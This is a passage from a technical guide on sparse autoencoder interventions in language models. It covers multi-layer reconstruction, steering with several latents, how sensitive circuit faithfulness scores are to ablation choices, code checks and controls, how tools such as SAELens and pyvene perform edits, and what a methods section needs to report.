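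*ReSAE* made decoder directions less redundant and reduced the increase in loss from replacing several activations in one run. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing activations at four, five or seven layers with ordinary SAE reconstructions raised the loss by 1.591–2.371, compared with 0.743–1.093 for *ReSAE*. Even with *ReSAE*, the geometric mean probability of the true next token fell to 34–48% of its original value, compared with 9–20% for ordinary SAEs.

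When *ReSAE* instead computed each reconstruction from an unmodified run, the loss rose by only 0.026–0.058. Each reconstruction replaces the entire residual stream, so the last one overwrites the effects of the earlier ones. The smaller figure therefore measures the quality of the final reconstruction, not how well several edits work together, and the difference can't be attributed entirely to errors building up from layer to layer.

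A better measure of interaction is the rise in loss from replacing several layers together, minus the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone. If two replacements each raise the loss by 0.5 alone, and together raise it by 0.7, the result is −0.3. In Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs had large negative values, so adding up the separate rises overestimated the joint rise. *ReSAE* had values much closer to zero with at least 80 active latents per token, which makes the joint rise easier to predict from the separate ones.

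Ordinary SAEs did better than *ReSAE* on some tests. With few active latents per token, they gave a lower loss when all four Pythia layers ran on reconstructions in sequence. They also did better in every tested setting when the researchers ablated latents to remove a misleading cue without harming the main task.

### Steering one latent or several

The Eiffel Tower experiment also tested whether steering at more layers helps. Louapre found 19 latents for the tower and steered either two of them, in layers 15 and 19, or eight, in layers 11 to 23. Both versions scored marginally higher than steering one latent. Fluency and instruction-following improved, but the answers included the concept slightly less.

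This result may understate what several latents can do, because good strengths were hard to find. Each trial used one prompt and one sampled answer, so its score was very noisy. Louapre used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next strengths to try from a statistical model of the scores, but may still have missed the best combination. If the search could set the extra strengths to zero, the best eight-latent setting can't be worse than the best single-latent one.

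The latents may also have been redundant. Those at layers 15 and 19 shared several of their top examples, so steering the first may already have activated the second. Louapre didn't measure how later latents responded, which would have tested this.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found a larger benefit from combining latents. They tried to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. In Gemma 2 9B, steering eight selected latents across several layers worked better than steering any one of them, but steering a large set chosen by correlation was sometimes worse than steering one good latent.

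Zhang and colleagues first steer latents one at a time and record which others become more active. They then favour latents that many others activate, and leave out layers after the most effective one because an edit at that layer already affects them. This selection may explain why the combination helped more than in the Eiffel Tower experiment, but eight edits can also add up to a larger total change than one.

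## How can a researcher tell whether a result depends on these choices?

The most direct way is to change one choice and rerun the experiment. When researchers did this with a well-known circuit in 2024, a published score of 87% rose above 100% under some reasonable settings and fell below 0% under others. Checking the code first is worthwhile because a bug can look exactly like a real dependence on method.

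### How far scores can move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested three published circuits. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. They also compared seven earlier studies on six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions and the size of the components, and found that no two studies had made the same set of choices.

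Their main case is a circuit in GPT-2 for prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The score is

recovered = (score of "Mary" − score of "John", circuit only) / (score of "Mary" − score of "John", full model)

The original study ablated whole components by replacing their outputs with averages, and it specified the token positions at which each component belonged to the circuit. This procedure gave the 87% figure. The table shows the results when Miller and colleagues changed the procedure.

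| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections between components | Much higher |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly for connections |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Much higher |

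Ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches the original hypothesis, and it produced a median well above 100%. This means the circuit alone gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did, which is a bad sign for a circuit meant to explain the model.

The last row involves no change to the model. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the ratios for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. A few of the real prompts had ratios of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model scores the two names almost equally.

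A second circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every component's output with its average gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as random guessing. Replacing each output with the one from a prompt about another athlete gave 0%, because that athlete always played a different sport. The circuit itself also scored 0% in this test. A score near zero can therefore reflect what Li and Janson call spoofing.

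Such disagreements can arise even when neither method is wrong. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew its true algorithm. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, while replacing the connection's value with one from another input preserves it, so the connection belongs to the circuit under the first method but not under the second. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as theirs.

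These experiments concern attention heads and MLPs, so the size of the changes may not carry over to SAE latents. Later results are mixed. Li and Subramani's main conclusion held under both zero and mean ablation, while Louapre and *AxBench* reached different conclusions about clamping, but their experiments were not matched.

### Three checks on the code

The checks below assume the program is meant to keep the error term. The first sets an active latent to its current value, and the second sets an inactive latent to zero. Neither should change the output. The third raises an active latent by 1 and compares the change in the activation with the decoder direction d_i, converted to the model's units. The table shows which common mistakes each check catches.

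| Mistake | Keep the current value | Zero an inactive latent | Raise by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the error | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Computing the error after the edit | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Reading the latent before the nonlinearity | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Adding the edit in the SAE's units | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Editing the wrong latent | Missed | Usually missed | Missed |

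It is easy to compute the error after the edit by mistake, which cancels the intervention without any warning. In the two-dimensional example, clamping latent 1 to 10 changes the reconstruction to (12.4, 3.2). If the program then subtracts this from the original activation, it gets an "error" of (−7.4, 0.3), and adding that back returns the unedited activation, (5, 3.5). A researcher who ran only the first two checks would conclude that the code was correct and that the latent had no effect.

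Setting a latent to its current value is a weak check for code that skips the reconstruction and adds (c − f_i) d_i directly. When c equals f_i, the code adds zero, so the check passes even if the direction or layer is wrong.

For the second check, the latent has to be inactive at every token the program edits, and the first token needs particular care. In Wu's SAE tutorial, the first token is a special token placed before a question about wormholes. There, 7,017 of about 16,000 latents have an activation above 1, compared with between 47 and 93 at each of the other 13 tokens. A latent that appears inactive throughout the question may therefore be strongly active at the special token.

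A program that edits the wrong latent still passes all three checks because it reads and writes the same wrong latent. A researcher can catch this error by comparing activations with published ones. Wu's tutorial does this for the SAE as a whole, and at all 14 tokens the number of active latents and the most active latent match the values in Gemma Scope's own tutorial. For a single latent, a researcher can run the model on a few of its published top examples and compare the activations.

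Rounding can make correct code fail the checks. Many programs run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values near 3,000 are 16 apart. Subtracting a reconstruction from a massive activation and adding it back may therefore not return the original number. Running the checks in 32-bit precision makes it easier to tell rounding from a bug.

None of these checks tests the position mask. Counting the edited positions in each pass does.

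### Controls for other causes

Correct code can still produce an effect that has little to do with the latent. If the program drops the reconstruction error, the right baseline is a run on the unedited reconstruction. Suppose accuracy is 80% in the untouched model, 65% on unedited reconstructions and 60% when the program also ablates a latent. Comparing 60% with 80% would attribute a 20-point drop to the ablation, although it lowered accuracy by only 5 points from the reconstruction baseline.

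The researcher should measure how much reconstruction degrades performance on the prompts used in the experiment, since the loss can be small on average on web text but large on the task. As with OpenVLA, the control is uninformative if the reconstructions alone ruin performance.

A second control changes a random latent by a vector of the same length. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) explains that this kind of control is necessary because an intervention that works at one location isn't enough evidence that the behaviour depends on that location. Interventions elsewhere may work just as well. Farrell and colleagues' results with random directions in the older Gemma model are an example.

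Matching the length takes care when the intervention is an ablation. In the example, zero ablation of latent 2 moves the activation by 4 units, but latent 1 has a value of only 2. Subtracting 4 d_1 as a control would push latent 1 to −2, past the zero that ablation would give. Better controls are latents that are about as active at the same tokens, so that setting them to zero removes a vector of similar length. Steering doesn't have this problem, because the program can add any direction at any length.

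One random latent is not enough for comparison, because a chosen latent that was no different from the others would still have the larger effect half of the time. Compared with 19 random latents, it would have the largest effect 5% of the time, and compared with 99, 1% of the time. These figures assume that the researcher picked the latent without looking at its effect on the test prompts.

Comparing a latent with random latents controls for the general disturbance an intervention causes, but it doesn't test whether the latent's label is correct. A latent labeled "French text" could easily have a larger effect on a French translation task than 99 random latents because it represents accented letters. Comparing it with latents that are active on the same texts but have different labels is a stricter test.

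### Changing the value and the mask

A researcher can then repeat the main test with a second ablation value and a second position mask. The invented results below show how many points of accuracy a model might lose in three such experiments.

| Zero, all tokens | Mean, all tokens | Zero, last token only | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 18 | The effect is stable and arises mostly at the last token |
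| 20 | 2 | 19 | The model needs the latent's usual level more than its variation |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | The latent matters mainly at earlier tokens |

Only the first result supports the same broad claim under all three settings. The others can still be useful, but the paper would have to make a narrower claim. For the second row, it would be wrong to claim that the model needs this latent to tell one prompt from another, even though zero ablation caused a large drop.

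The settings may agree because they share an error. All three use the same SAE and probably the same code, so a wrong latent number or a fault in the SAE would affect all of them. Training a second SAE, or using another public one for the same layer, tests the finding more independently.

Running more versions of a test also raises the chance of a false positive. If four independent versions each had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 19% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the main version in advance and reporting all the others.

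### What common tools do

Readers can tell little about which edit an experiment used from the name of its software package. The table compares five tools and draws on SAELens' *Usage Guide*, Neuronpedia's *Steering*, *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), the pyvene documentation, and the paper on *circuit-tracer*.

| Tool | Edit | Error term | Scale | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Example sets a latent to zero | Left out unless the user switches it on | Expects unprocessed model activations | Example edits all, including the first |
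| Neuronpedia | Adds a vector | Kept, since it edits the activation itself | Strength times an overall multiplier | Special tokens optional; prompt tokens not specified |
| nnsight | The user's own code | The user's choice | The user's choice | The user's choice |
| pyvene | Replaces activations by default; SAE tutorial adds a vector | Kept in the tutorial | Tutorial uses the decoder direction as released | User selects; tutorial includes the prompt |
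| circuit-tracer | Sets a transcoder latent to a value | Not specified for the default method | The latent's own units | User selects |

SAELens lets a researcher run the same edit with and without the SAE's reconstruction error, the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction. The default omits the error, so the guide's example for ablating a latent runs the model on the edited reconstruction alone. Keeping the error takes one extra line of code, and the user can then set it to zero through a separate hook. SAELens also recommends loading the language model without the usual weight processing, because that processing changes the activations and may break the SAE.

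Neuronpedia offers two alternatives to addition. One multiplies the activation's component along the vector by the chosen strength, and the other caps the component at that strength. Both act on the whole projection, so neither is clamping in Templeton and colleagues' sense. The documentation describes a negative strength as removing a feature, but the default method only subtracts a fixed amount.

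Neuronpedia's multiplier is easy to overlook. The example request in its documentation has a strength of 38.5 and a multiplier of 4, so the program adds 154 times the vector. A paper that reported only the strength would understate the edit by a factor of four.

nnsight has no standard SAE edit because users write interventions as ordinary code, so readers can't tell from "we steered with nnsight" which edit was made. Louapre used it to add a decoder direction, while an example in the SAELens guide uses it to zero the ten most active latents at every token and drops the SAE's reconstruction error.

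The standard intervention in pyvene replaces an activation with one from another input, and the library has separate classes for adding, subtracting and zeroing. Wu's tutorial steers a model by adding a decoder direction for time travel, multiplied by 100. When asked whether poodles or doodles are cuter, the steered model describes a "time-travel" doodle. Another pyvene class swaps a latent's value between two inputs. Its documentation doesn't specify whether the SAE's reconstruction error is kept, so anyone using it should run the check that sets the latent to its current value.

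In *circuit-tracer*, the user gives a layer, a token position, a latent and a new value. The program uses iterative patching unless the user asks for constrained patching. It can run on either of two underlying libraries, and according to its package page, the nnsight version may lack some functions. The choice of library and the software version therefore belong in the paper too.

### What a paper has to report

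Ordinary phrases in a methods section, such as "layer 20", can be ambiguous. Neuronpedia's sample code for a custom vector attaches it to the input of layer 20, whereas Wu's tutorial edits the output of layer 20, so the two edits are one layer apart.

Token positions have a similar problem. *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024) describes location 3 as the third token, but the code counts from zero, so in "The capital of Spain is" it edits "Spain", the fourth token.

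"Ablated" can also mean several things. One *circuit-tracer* demonstration changes a model's answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas from Austin to Sacramento. A caption describes the Texas latents as ablated, but the experiment multiplied them by −4. It also set the California latents to 10 times their original value. These latents were probably inactive on the Dallas prompt, so "original" presumably means their value on a separate prompt about Oakland. The text and the results chart also word the Dallas prompt differently, which could change the position of the edited word.

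An intervention's strength needs a stated unit, because clamping the Eiffel Tower latent to "10" could mean setting it to 10 or to ten times its highest recorded activation of 47.7. In Louapre's trials on Neuronpedia, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

A complete description of a simple ablation could look like this:

> We used the base version of Gemma 2 2B in 32-bit precision, without weight processing. The SAE is the Gemma Scope release for the output of layer 20, counting layers from 0, with a width of 16k and an average of 71 active latents per token. We chose latent 10004 using 200 prompts that do not appear in the test. At each edited token, we read the latent's activation f after the threshold and added −f d to the model's activation, where d is the decoder direction as released. This sets the latent to zero and keeps the reconstruction error. We edited every prompt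 token except the special token at the start, and all later layers recomputed normally. On 500 test prompts, we measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct next token relative to the untouched model. We repeated the test by setting the latent to its mean over all edited tokens of the test prompts, and again by zeroing it at the last prompt token only. As a control, we zeroed each of 99 random latents whose contributions at the edited tokens were similar in length to those of latent 10004. Our public code lists all prompts, random seeds and software versions.

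This example predicts a single token, so it needs no settings for generating text. A steering paper should also report the strengths tested, the method for choosing among them, the sampling temperature, the maximum answer length, whether the edit also acts on generated tokens, and the exact instructions for any model that grades the answers. Answer length is easy to neglect. Louapre chose the strength using answers of up to 256 tokens but ran the final evaluation with up to 512, which gives a steered model twice as many tokens in which to start repeating itself.
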